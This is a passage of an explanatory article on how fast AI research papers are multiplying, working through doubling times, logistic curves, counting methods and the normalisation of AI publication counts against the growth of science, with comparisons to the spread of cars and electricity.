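# The Growth of AI Research Papers Compared with the Historical Spread of Cars and Electricity

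## Growth rates, doubling times and S-shaped curves

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) report their work in journal articles, conference papers and preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without peer review. The number of these papers has risen for many years, and people often cite the rise as a sign of how fast AI itself is advancing. A common version of this argument is that AI papers are multiplying exponentially, as the use of cars and electricity once did, so AI is advancing at a comparable or faster pace.

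In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) class AI with the steam engine and electricity as a "general-purpose technology", one that can enter virtually every sector of the economy. They write that AI is growing exponentially, "far exceeding the pace of traditional technological advancement". As evidence, they give doubling times for technical performance, research and development, and investment, and compare them with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics on global problems, cites the growth of the research field and of corporate investment as reasons to expect AI to keep becoming more powerful.

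The full argument has three steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

- The count is right. Someone has to decide which papers are about AI, find them, and apply the same rule to every year.
- The comparison is fair. The figures for papers, cars and electricity have to measure the same kind of growth, at stages that bear comparison.
- The count tracks progress. More papers have to mean more knowledge, or more capable AI systems, and in something like the same proportion.

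Doubts about what a count of papers measures are as old as bibliometrics, the measurement of research through counts of publications, citations and authors. Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, in their foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, call its author, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, the father of the field. Price described the exponential growth of science in two books of the early 1960s and expected it to level off. He had begun counting a decade earlier, and in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) he warned that making a measurement is much easier than finding out what one has measured. He found it difficult to decide whether a paper belongs to the field and whether it is good enough to count as a contribution. He gave all papers equal weight anyway, arguing that the total still works as an index of activity so long as the mix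 of important and minor papers stays roughly constant over the period. This condition matters for AI because, if the mix shifts, the count can keep its old growth rate while the amount of worthwhile work grows faster or slower.

### Flows, stocks and rates

A flow is an amount per period, such as papers per year or kilowatt-hours per year. A stock is an amount in existence at a date, such as the cars on a country's register or all the AI papers written so far. The two are easy to confuse on a graph because both usually rise. Scrapping removes cars from the stock, but papers stay in the running total, so the stock of papers cannot fall even if research stops.

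The annual growth rate is the average percentage by which a quantity rises each year, compounded so that each year's percentage applies to the level reached the year before. Growth is exponential when this percentage stays constant or, as Price put it, when the increase at any time is proportional to the amount already there. Everyday usage is looser. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) explains "exponential" as a number that "keeps going up faster", which is also true of many other kinds of growth. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 goes up faster at every step, yet its percentage growth falls from 300% to 56%. A steepening curve is therefore weak evidence of exponential growth, and one has to check whether the percentage stays constant.

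The formula for exponential growth is

N(t) = N₀·exp(rt)

Here N₀ is the starting amount, t is the number of years since the start, and exp is the exponential function, which raises 2.718… to the power in the brackets. The continuous growth rate, r, treats growth as compounding at every instant instead of once a year. The annual growth rate is exp(r) − 1, which is higher than r when the quantity is growing. The formula also applies to quantities other than papers. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses it for world energy demand, a flow measured in exajoules per year.

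The doubling time T is the time a quantity takes to double at a constant rate. Setting N(T) equal to 2N₀ gives exp(rT) = 2, and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

T = ln(2)/r = 0.693/r

The starting amount drops out, so a small field and a large one with the same r double in the same time.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts annual AI publications at about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024.

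1. The ratio of the two is 2.53, and its natural logarithm is 0.928.
2. Dividing by 11 years gives a continuous growth rate r of 0.0844.
3. The annual growth rate is exp(0.0844) − 1, or about 8.8%.
4. The doubling time is 0.693/0.0844, or about 8.2 years.

Mistakenly putting the annual rate into the doubling formula would give 7.9 years. The error is harmless here, but it grows with the rate. A quantity that rises 100% a year doubles in one year, but the wrong calculation gives about eight months.

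The calculation also uses only the first and last years, so the average would be the same whether the number of papers rose steadily or surged and then slowed. An unusual first or last year would change the average.

Whether one counts annual output (the flow) or the running total (the stock) makes a far bigger difference. If output had grown at exactly 8.8% in each of those years, a running total starting in 2013 would have climbed from 102,000 to about 2.0 million by 2024, a rise of 31% a year with a doubling time of about two and a half years. The running total grows much faster than annual output, though it counts the same papers, because it starts from a single year's output and ignores everything before 2013. If the exponential growth and the record of it both went back indefinitely, the stock would equal the flow divided by r, and the two would grow at the same rate.

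A running total can also mislead in the opposite direction. A field that produces 100 papers every year doubles its total in its second year but adds only 5% to it in its twenty-first. The usual bibliometric formulas can produce this effect. *Global Trends in Application of Stereology as a Quantitative Tool*, a survey of papers on a method of measuring biological structures, calculates the growth rate as (ln N₂ − ln N₁)/(t₂ − t₁), where N₁ and N₂ are cumulative counts in the years t₁ and t₂. It then divides 0.693 by this rate to get the doubling time. The growth rate it reports drifts downward over five decades, even though about half of all the papers date from the last twelve years. Such a rate can fall even while a field publishes more every year. A comparison between the growth of AI papers and that of cars therefore has to make clear whether each figure covers a year's additions or everything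 accumulated so far.

### Why an exponential is straight on a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary graph an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward, and where it seems to take off depends mostly on how the vertical axis is drawn. A logarithmic scale removes this impression. Equal distances on it stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 papers is as tall as the step from 100,000 to 200,000. Taking logarithms of the growth formula shows what happens to the curve:

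ln N(t) = ln N₀ + rt

This is the equation of a straight line with slope r. In *The Big Crunch*, Goodstein (1994) reads a straight line as pure exponential growth on one of Price's best-known graphs. The graph plots the cumulative number of scientific journals founded worldwide on a logarithmic vertical axis against the year on a linear horizontal axis. This cumulative number is an unusual stock because it still includes journals that have closed.

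Changing the unit of measurement on a logarithmic scale moves a line up or down without changing its slope, so readers can directly compare the slopes for papers, cars and kilowatt-hours on one graph. Some authors add guide lines of known slope to help. Larsen and von Ins, in a chart that appears on OpenWetWare's *Number of scientific abstracts by year*, draw lines for a doubling time of 15 years, or 4.73% growth a year, so that readers can see whether a series rises faster or slower. Where a series bends below its earlier straight line, its percentage growth has slowed, even if the yearly increase in absolute numbers is still getting larger.

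A logarithmic scale makes large misses look small. On an axis that runs from 1,000 to 1,000,000, a series that falls 20% short of its trend sits below the line by about 3% of the height of the graph. Statistical fitting is safer than judging by eye. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014) regresses the logarithm of a yearly count on the year, so that every year contributes to the estimate and the slope is the continuous growth rate. For long records it uses segmented regression, which joins several straight lines end to end and estimates both their slopes and the years in which the slope changes. A single growth rate for the whole record would average over any such change.

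### Curves that level off

Exponential growth of anything physical stops sooner or later. The standard model for growth that slows as it nears a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with the formula

x(t) = K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·exp(−rt))

In this formula, x(t) is the level at time t, x₀ is the level at the start, and K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. As before, r is a continuous growth rate, but here it is the rate the quantity would have if there were no ceiling. At t = 0 the exponential term equals 1 and the formula gives x₀. As t grows, that term shrinks towards zero and x approaches K. The growth rate at any moment is r·(1 − x/K), which is close to r while x is small compared with K, half of r when x is half of K, and close to zero when x is near K.

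A hypothetical example makes it easier to see how S-shaped growth differs from exponential growth. In this example, 1% of households own a technology at the start, r is 0.3, and the ceiling is 100% of households.

| Years since start | Exponential growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 17% |
| 15 | 90% | 48% |
| 20 | 403% | 80% |
| 25 | 1,808% | 95% |

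For the first five years, the two columns are too close for almost any survey to distinguish. By year 20 the exponential column has four owners for every household, which is impossible. The ceiling is also very hard to estimate from the early years, because lowering it from 100% to 50% would only change the logistic value in year 5 from 4.3% to 4.2%.

The logistic column is an example of a diffusion curve, which plots the share of possible users who have taken up a technology against time. The share can be of households, adults or firms, and this choice determines what 100% means. Real diffusion curves need not follow the logistic formula exactly, but they also cannot pass 100%, so their growth rate depends heavily on when it is measured. Ownership can double from 1% to 2%, or from 20% to 40%, but it cannot double from 60%. Comparing AI papers with the early years of the car therefore makes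 their growth of 8.8% a year look slow, while choosing the years when most households already had a car makes it look fast.

The spread of cars and electricity can each be measured in several ways, and only some of these measures have a fixed ceiling. The share of households with a car cannot exceed 100%, but the number of registered cars can keep rising after that share levels off, because households can buy more cars and the number of households can grow. The share of homes with an electricity connection has the same limit, but annual consumption in kilowatt-hours can keep rising as connected homes add appliances. "Electricity grew exponentially" can therefore refer to connections or consumption, and their growth curves may have quite different shapes.

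A count of papers resembles the consumption series more than the ownership series. There is no fixed number of possible papers, and one researcher can write many. The number of researchers, their funding and reviewers' time presumably limit the count, but all of these can change, and none gives a value for K. Some researchers still fit logistic curves to paper counts. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models the development of AI as a combination of several logistic curves, and uses the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023 as one of its tests. That gives 16 yearly totals for each of nine subjects. Unlike the ceiling for household ownership, which is roughly known in advance, the ceiling for papers has to be estimated from the fit. If the totals are still on the steep part of the curve, very different values of K will fit them almost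 equally well.

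## Counts of AI papers and the growth rates they give

Every growth rate for AI papers starts from a count, and whoever makes the count has to take four steps.

1. Choose a database. Some databases hold only selected journals and proceedings, others hold almost anything with a title and an author, and a preprint server such as arXiv holds only what authors upload.
2. Decide which of its papers are about AI.
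3. Remove duplicates. The same work can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and a preprint filed under several subjects turns up in the list for each one.
4. Assign each paper to a year. The dates of posting, acceptance and publication can fall in different years.

Some errors in these steps change the size of a count but not its growth rate. If a count misses the same 30% of papers every year, its totals are too low but its growth rate is right. If every paper enters the database a year after it was finished, an exponential curve shifts by one year and its growth rate stays the same. The growth rate is wrong when the missing share or the delay changes during the period.

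### Deciding what is an AI paper

The simplest way to count AI papers is to search a database for a phrase. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity*, searched for "artificial intelligence" in the Web of Science, a database of selected journals and proceedings, and found 9,734 papers from 2008 to 2017. Only 834 of them date from 2013, a year for which Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI papers. The Web of Science is more selective, but most of this roughly 120-fold gap must come from papers on topics such as neural networks and machine translation whose authors had no reason to use the phrase. The count also depends on how popular the phrase is. The yearly total rose 41% in 2017, and some of those researchers may have been doing the same work as before under a more popular name.

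A longer list of search terms catches more AI papers, but also more papers that are only peripherally about AI. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) decided against keyword searches in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* because AI concepts now appear in so many disciplines that a search could return a large number of these peripheral papers.

Researchers can count AI preprints using the subject categories that authors choose when they upload a paper to arXiv. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) used four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, neural and evolutionary computing, and the statistics category for machine learning. This leaves out image recognition papers filed only under computer vision. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) used eight, including computer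 vision, language and robotics. They also point out that the categories, which follow a 1998 classification of computing, don't include one for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. When they sorted the preprints by topic words, 32.5% fell under deep learning.

A classifier works from the text of each paper instead. Stanford HAI uses the CSO Classifier, a program for sorting computer science papers by their titles, abstracts and similar data. The program relies on an ontology, a structured list of 15,000 topics with 166,000 relationships between them. It applies three steps to each paper:

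- It looks for exact matches between the text and the names of topics.
- It uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words have similar numbers, to infer topics that the text does not name.
- It removes outliers and adds the broader areas to which the remaining topics belong.

A paper on prompt engineering can therefore enter the count even if the words "artificial intelligence" appear nowhere in it.

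Classifiers miss some AI papers and wrongly include other papers, and both mistakes can distort measured growth. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI papers and wrongly labels 5% of other computer science papers as AI. In a year with 100 AI papers and 900 others, it counts 90 + 45 = 135. If the AI papers then triple to 300 and the others stay at 900, it counts 270 + 45 = 315. The count grows only 2.3-fold while the field grows threefold, because the number of wrongly included papers changes with the rest of computer science, which did not grow. If the classifier instead catches a larger share of AI papers over time, the count overstates growth. A rise in this share from 70% to 90% over 11 years, perhaps because authors settled on standard terms, would add about 2.3 percentage points to the annual growth rate. These error rates are hypothetical, but errors need not be large to matter for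 a field that grows by 8.8% a year.

Another method is to count the papers accepted by AI conferences, which leaves the organisers to decide what qualifies as an AI paper. Khanbayov and Kurban counted papers at five leading conferences: ACL for computational linguistics, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning. Such counts are easy to reproduce. Khanbayov and Kurban's NeurIPS totals for 2017 to 2024 agree to within 2% with Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a table on a community website that tracks conferences. However, the five conferences are a small part of the field. The 14,399 papers they accepted in 2024 equal less than 6% of Stanford HAI's total for that year.

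A conference count can also reflect the size of the programme more than the amount of research. According to Paper Copilot, NeurIPS accepted between 150 and 152 papers each year from 1995 to 2000. Between 2001 and 2005, submissions rose from 650 to 822, but acceptances rose only from 197 to 207. Space seems to matter less now. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs write that space played a negligible role compared with scientific merit, and that they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold.

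### The broadest count

Stanford HAI counts 258,000 AI papers for 2024, using data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, authors and institutions. The count grew 6.3% in 2024, below the average of 8.8% a year since 2013. At 6.3% a year, it would double in 11.3 years.

The slowdown in 2024 is less certain than the 11-year average growth rate, because a catalogue can keep adding papers for past years and the most recent year has had the least time for additions. If the 2024 total were still 3% short, the true increase that year would be 9.6%, slightly above the average of the preceding ten years. The same shortfall would raise the 11-year average only from 8.8% to 9.1%.

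Stanford HAI notes that its count includes only English-language publications in computer science, so it misses papers in Chinese journals and most applications of AI that appear in, say, medical journals. It also notes that some research is in no index. The count overstates growth if researchers have been switching from other languages to English, and understates it if AI has spread faster outside computer science than within it. The AI Index has used OpenAlex only since 2025, so these figures can't safely be combined with those in earlier editions.

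The breakdown by type of publication is rougher than the overall count. Authors often post a paper on arXiv before a journal or conference publishes it, and the catalogue may take time to record the later venue. Stanford HAI's chart for 2024 shows about 124,000 journal papers, 62,500 papers in repositories such as arXiv, and 62,000 conference papers, with books and other types making up the rest. The accompanying text puts the journal share at 62.8%, but 124,000 is only 48% of the 258,000 total. The chart's categories also add up to about 264,000, some 6,000 more than that total.

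The conference share is less problematic. It fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, which implies that conference papers rose from about 37,000 to 62,000, or 4.7% a year. Some 2024 conference papers may still be counted as repository papers, so the true rate is probably a little higher, but it is far below the growth of the best-known AI conferences.

### Faster growth at arXiv and the leading conferences

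The fastest rates come from arXiv, but they only cover the years up to 2020. Krenn and colleagues studied 143,000 AI papers from 1992 to 2020 and found that the number posted each month doubled roughly every 23 months, which is 44% growth a year. Tang and colleagues counted 117,509 preprints from 1993 to 2019, after removing duplicates, and found that the yearly number rose about tenfold every six years. This is 47% growth a year, with a doubling time of 22 months.

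Tenfold growth every six years does not fit the whole period that Tang and colleagues cover. They report fewer than 30 AI preprints a year about 25 years before their study and 33,396 in 2019. At the tenfold rate, 30 a year would have grown to about 440,000. The actual increase was at least 1,100-fold, or about 32% a year, with a doubling time of 2.5 years. The tenfold rate can therefore describe only a shorter period of faster growth.

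The same paper defines "Innovation Speed" as the number of preprints per hour, calculated from the average interval between consecutive preprints. This is the annual count in different units, because the intervals add up to the time between the year's first and last preprints, and the average is that time divided by the number of intervals. With 33,396 preprints in 2019, the average interval is 0.262 hours, or 3.8 preprints an hour. Innovation Speed rose 148-fold between 1994 and 2019, or 22% a year. This is lower than the 32% calculated from "fewer than 30" preprints, because the 39-hour interval in 1994 corresponds to about 225 preprints a year. The "fewer than 30" may refer to 1993. When the starting numbers are this small, moving the baseline by one year can change the growth rate by ten percentage points.

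Neither arXiv rate is likely to have lasted. At 47% a year, the 33,396 preprints of 2019 would have grown to about 227,000 in 2024. That is close to nine tenths of all the AI papers Stanford HAI counts for that year across journals, conferences and repositories.

The more recent conference figures come from Khanbayov and Kurban, who count 2,445 accepted papers at the five conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, an average growth of 29.9% a year. They write that growth was moderate until 2021 and accelerated noticeably from 2022. This is true of the number of papers added each year, but the percentage growth rate fell from an average of 34% a year between 2017 and 2021 to 26% between 2021 and 2025. Growth was fastest in 2018 and 2019, at 48% and 50%. It was only 11% in 2022 but 38% in 2025.

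For NeurIPS there are figures for submissions as well as acceptances. NeurIPS reports 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, which is 17.9% a year and a doubling time of 4.2 years. The choice of 2020 makes the growth look slow, because submissions had jumped 40% that year and then dipped in 2021. With the earlier totals from Paper Copilot, one can calculate the average growth up to 2025 from other starting years:

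| Starting year | Submissions in that year | Annual growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,240 | 26.7% |
| 2019 | 6,743 | 21.4% |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 17.9% |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 24.0% |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 32.2% |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 37.7% |

All six rates are for the same conference and end in the same year, but the choice of starting year can make its growth look rapid or modest.

Accepted papers at NeurIPS grew 22.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, faster than submissions, because the acceptance rate rose from 20% to 24.5%. Submissions are also a poor count of distinct papers, because authors can send a rejected paper to the next conference, where it is counted again. The NeurIPS main track rejected more than 16,000 papers in 2025.

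Small differences in definition can cause much larger errors. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists three tracks, but its figures of 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances cover only the main track. Paper Copilot's entry for 2025 has only 5,526 submissions and an acceptance rate of 95%, because it includes few of the rejected papers. Calculating growth from this entry would give a 65% fall in submissions from the previous year, although they actually rose by 38%.

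The number of accepted papers rose sharply in 2026. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, report 7,896 main-track papers for NeurIPS, 6,352 for ICML and 5,355 for ICLR. These totals are about 49%, 87% and 45% higher than in 2025. Together, the three conferences accepted 19,603 papers, almost as many as all five had the year before. One year is too short to establish a new growth rate, and the increase may have causes other than more research.

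Comparisons within a year are even less reliable. ACL Rolling Review, which runs shared peer review for language technology conferences, reports 17,087 submissions in May 2026, up from 10,518 in January (*An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, 2026). If that rate of increase continued, submissions would grow by more than 300% a year. But the number of papers in a cycle depends partly on which conference deadlines are near, so a fair comparison would be between May 2026 and May 2025.

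### Why the doubling times differ

The table below converts the main results to annual growth rates and doubling times. It includes rates for single years to show how much they can differ from the averages.

| Count | Period | Source | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science | 2013–2024 | Stanford HAI | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| The same, latest year only | 2023–2024 | Stanford HAI | 6.3% | 11.3 years |
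| Papers found with the phrase "artificial intelligence" | 2008–2017 | Ahmad and colleagues | 16.5% | 4.5 years |
| Monthly preprints in four arXiv categories | Record to 2020 | Krenn and colleagues | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Preprints in eight arXiv categories, stated rate | Record to 2019 | Tang and colleagues | 47% | 1.8 years |
| The same, from first and last totals | About 25 years to 2019 | Tang and colleagues | At least 32% | At most 2.5 years |
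| Accepted papers at five conferences | 2017–2025 | Khanbayov and Kurban | 29.9% | 2.7 years |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2020–2025 | NeurIPS | 17.9% | 4.2 years |
| NeurIPS accepted papers | 1987–2026 | Sokolov and Kogan | 12.2% | 6.0 years |
| The same, latest year only | 2025–2026 | Sokolov and Kogan | 49% | 1.7 years |

Estimates of the doubling time for AI papers, excluding those based on a single year, range from about two to eight years, and Douglas and Verstyuk's long-run estimate is ten years. Most of the differences come from the period and venues covered, how broadly AI is defined, and the move to preprints.

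The growth rate depends on the period measured, even at a single venue. According to Paper Copilot, NeurIPS submissions grew by 8.3% a year from 2005 to 2014 and by 33% a year from 2014 to 2020. An average that includes the slow years, such as the one from 1987 to 2026, will be far lower than one that starts with the deep learning boom of the 2010s.

Growth rates differ between conferences even over the same years. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, papers at CVPR grew by 17.6% a year from 2017 to 2025, doubling every 4.3 years, while those at ICLR grew by 44% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. Khanbayov and Kurban write that ACL grew fastest, but in their table ICLR grew nineteenfold and ACL thirteenfold. ICLR started the period as the smallest of the five conferences, with 198 papers. All five grew faster than AI conference papers in general, for which Stanford HAI's figures imply growth of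 about 5% a year since 2013. Part of the growth at the leading conferences therefore probably came from papers shifting to them from elsewhere.

The main reason for the very short doubling times at arXiv is the move to preprints. In the 1990s arXiv received only on the order of 100 AI preprints a year, according to Tang and colleagues, while NeurIPS alone published about 150 papers. Most AI research at the time evidently never reached arXiv. As posting there became more common, the count rose both because there were more papers and because researchers posted a larger share of them.

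A simple model gives a rough size for this effect. If the number of preprints equals the number of papers multiplied by the share that authors post, the continuous growth rate of preprints is the sum of the growth rates of papers and of the share. Suppose papers grow at 0.084 a year, as in Stanford HAI's count, and preprints at 0.362, as Krenn and colleagues found. The share posted then has to grow at 0.278 a year, which doubles it every two and a half years and could take it from 5% to 100% in about 11 years. After that, preprints could grow no faster than papers, because the share follows a diffusion curve with a ceiling of 100%, while the number of papers has no fixed ceiling. The two rates come from different periods and definitions, so this is only an illustration.

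A count's growth rate depends on how broadly it defines AI, because the growth of a total is a weighted average of the growth of its parts. A broad count includes long-established subjects that grow slowly, while a narrow one can consist almost entirely of fast-growing ones. Tang and colleagues found that deep learning preprints on one website arrived 1,064 times as fast in 2019 as in 1994, compared with 148 times for all AI preprints on the same site. Over those 25 years, the increases average 32% and 22% a year.

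Stanford HAI's 8.8% a year is the best of these figures for AI research as a whole. It counts journals, conferences and repositories together, so it covers the most papers and is least affected by researchers moving from one kind of venue to another. Its main weakness is that it covers only English-language computer science. The two-year doubling times are better evidence of how quickly researchers started using arXiv, and of how quickly machine learning grew within AI, than of growth in the field's total output.

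### A formula that gives growth where there is none

Some published growth rates for research fields are wrong because of the formula used, even if the count is accurate. Ahmad and colleagues report that the "relative growth rate" of the AI literature reached 1.54 in 2017, with a doubling time of 0.45 years. Their yearly totals rose from 527 in 2008 to 2,085 in 2017, which gives a doubling time of 4.5 years, ten times as long.

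The usual formula, the one in the stereology survey, compares successive running totals:

R = ln(total this year) − ln(total last year)

The columns in the table that Ahmad and colleagues print show a different calculation:

R = ln(total this year) − ln(papers published this year)

For 2017, the substituted formula gives ln(9,734) − ln(2,085) = 1.54. The correct calculation is ln(9,734) − ln(7,649) = 0.24, which means the running total had a doubling time of 2.9 years. The substituted formula measures how many times larger the accumulated literature is than the latest year's output, rather than growth, and this ratio tends to rise just because the literature accumulates.

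The earlier example of a field that publishes exactly 100 papers a year shows the fault. After n years its running total is 100n, so the formula gives ln(100n) − ln(100) = ln(n), which rises every year.

| Year | Papers that year | Running total | R, faulty formula | Doubling time from faulty R (years) | R, correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
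| 3 | 100 | 300 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 1.61 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 1.79 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 100 | 700 | 1.95 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 2.08 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 2.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Annual output is constant in this example, yet by the tenth year the faulty formula implies that the literature doubles in less than four months. The formula gives this stagnant field a "growth rate" of 2.30 in its tenth year, higher than the 1.54 it gives the AI literature, whose annual output nearly quadrupled over ten years.

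Ahmad and Batcha (2020) made the same calculation in *Identifying and Mapping the Global Research Output on Coronavirus Disease*. They counted 6,071 papers on coronaviruses in the Web of Science from 2011 to 20 March 2020. Annual output was almost the same in 2014 (715 papers) and 2019 (714 papers), but their growth rate rose from 1.12 to 2.08. It peaked at 2.76 in 2020, when their data covered less than three months and only 383 papers. The faulty rate is larger when the latest year has few papers, so the incomplete year looked like a surge. The two papers share two authors, so they provide little evidence of how widespread the mistake is.

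Ahmad and colleagues made two other errors that could mislead anyone using their results. For 2011 they entered the logarithm of 678 as 8.28 instead of 6.52. This made the year's growth rate −0.49, which they converted into a doubling time of 1.4 years by dropping the minus sign. They also give an average growth rate of "0.862%" a year, which they found by dividing each year's output by the next year's. A ratio of 0.862 means that output typically grew by about 16% a year.

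Under steady exponential growth, the faulty formula even gives higher growth rates to fields that grow more slowly. After a long period of such growth, the running total is about the latest year's output divided by r, so the formula gives ln(1/r). This is 2.5 for a field growing at 8.8% a year and 1.0 for one growing at 44%.

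## Adjusting the counts for the growth of science

Stanford HAI's count of AI papers grew by 8.8% a year from 2013 to 2024, but researchers in most other fields also published more. The count would therefore have risen even if AI had only kept pace with the rest of science. Measuring how much of the growth is particular to AI requires knowing how fast science grows and dividing the AI count by a broader count of papers.

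### How fast science grows

Bornmann and Mutz used two kinds of data in their 2014 study. They counted the 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, and found that annual output grew by about 3% a year, doubling in about 24 years. To reach further back, they took the 756 million references in those publications and sorted them by the year of the cited work, starting in 1650. Segmented regression divided this longer record into four phases:

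- Until about 1750, the number of cited works grew by less than 1% a year and took roughly 150 years to double.
- From then until the period between the world wars, it grew by slightly less than 3% a year.
- From the interwar years to about the start of the 21st century, it grew by about 8% a year and doubled in about nine years.
- In the final years it fell, because the newest works had had little time to collect citations.

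If science as a whole grew by 8% a year, AI papers, at 8.8%, would barely have outpaced it. But Bornmann and Mutz think that the references overstate growth, because researchers cite recent work more than old work. If science produced the same number of papers every year, and interest in a paper halved every ten years, each year's papers would still get 7.2% more references than the previous year's. If interest halved every 14 years, true growth of 3% a year would look like growth of about 8%.

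In 2021 Bornmann and Mutz repeated the analysis with Robin Haunschild, using publications from four databases, one of which had usable data going back to 1670. Where a database lacked the early years, they used statistical estimates. A single exponential curve for the whole period gave growth of 4.10% a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years, but a model with separate growth phases fitted much better.

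| Phase | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

These rates are for the running total of papers, while the 3% from 2014 is for annual output. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz attribute the difference between 3% and 4.10% to the longer period. The longer period can't explain all of it, because the phase since 1952 includes all the years from 1980 to 2012 and still has a rate of 5.08%. The broader databases probably account for some of the gap. The use of a running total may account for more, since its growth rate changes slowly when annual output slows down.

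They also tested Price's expectation that science would level off. Across all publications, a logistic curve fitted worse than an exponential one. For the physical and technical sciences it fitted slightly better, but in both cases the segmented model fitted far better than either curve. A ceiling is still plausible in the long run because research needs people and money. British papers have increased by 4.97% a year since 1780, while Britain's gross domestic product has grown by only 3.05% a year since 1700, even before adjusting for inflation.

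Growth may also be slowing too gradually for such tests to detect. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (Zhang, 2022) fits the logarithm of the number of papers in Microsoft's academic database to t/ln(t) instead of t. The growth rate on that curve falls by only a tenth between t = 100 and t = 200, so the curve is nearly impossible to distinguish from an exponential over a few decades.

NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), a report by the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, best matches the period of the AI count. It counts 2.19 million papers worldwide in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024, which is growth of 4.9% a year and a doubling time of 14.6 years. Like the AI count, these figures are for annual output.

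### AI papers as a share of all papers

If A is the number of AI papers and N the number of all papers, AI's share is S = A/N. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln S = ln A − ln N

Each term changes at its own continuous growth rate, so

r(share) = r(AI papers) − r(all papers)

AI papers grow at a rate of 0.0844 and scientific papers as a whole at NCSES's rate of 0.0475, so the general growth of science accounts for more than half of the AI rate. AI's share of papers grows at the difference, 0.0369, or 3.8% a year. At that rate the share doubles in about 19 years, while the number of AI papers doubles in 8.2 years.

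The result depends on which estimate of scientific growth one subtracts:

| Estimate for all science | Growth of science | Growth of AI's share | Doubling time of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual papers, 2014–2024 (NCSES) | 4.9% | 3.8% | 19 years |
| Running total since 1952 (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz) | 5.1% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Running total, whole record (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz) | 4.1% | 4.5% | 16 years |
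| Annual papers, 1980–2012 (Bornmann and Mutz) | 3.0% | 5.7% | 13 years |

NCSES's figure is the most suitable because it covers almost the same years as the AI count. The lowest estimate of scientific growth, which makes AI look most exceptional, ends in 2012, before the AI count begins.

The size of AI's share of all papers is less certain than its growth. Dividing Stanford HAI's 258,000 AI papers by NCSES's 3.53 million papers gives 7.3% for 2024, but Stanford HAI includes preprints, while NCSES leaves out working papers. NCSES has also removed between 5% and 9% of papers every year since 2014 because of doubts about journals' standards, according to the technical appendix, the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025). Multiplying computer science's share of NCSES's papers, 14%, by AI's share of computer science papers in Stanford HAI's data, 40.9%, gives a lower figure of 5.7%. AI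 papers in computer science therefore probably make up around 6% or 7% of all papers.

Dividing the number of AI papers by the number of all papers removes growth that AI shares with other fields, such as growth from new universities, new journals and more scientists. It can't correct distortions that affect AI more than other fields. Krenn and colleagues' arXiv growth rate of 44% a year falls only to 37% after this adjustment, and much of the remaining growth comes from the move to preprints.

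AI's share of papers can also change because the rest of science changes, even if AI research does not. NCSES cites an estimate that the output of paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell authorship, doubles every 1.5 years. If these papers enter other fields faster than they enter AI, AI's share will be too low. The size of the adjustment also depends on the country. China and India supplied about 65% of the increase in the world's papers between 2014 and 2024, while American output rose by less than 3%. Adjusting the growth of American AI papers for the growth of all American papers would therefore change it very little.

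Single years are unreliable even after normalisation. In 2023 AI papers increased by 19.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and all papers by 1.5%, so AI's share rose by 18%. In 2024 AI papers grew by 6.3% and all papers by 7.3%, so the share fell by about 1%. Researchers are unlikely to have changed direction so abruptly, and changes in the catalogue are a more likely cause. The proportion of AI papers with no known country rose from 21% to 39% in 2024, which Stanford HAI thinks reflects changes in the coverage of its data.

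### AI papers as a share of computer science

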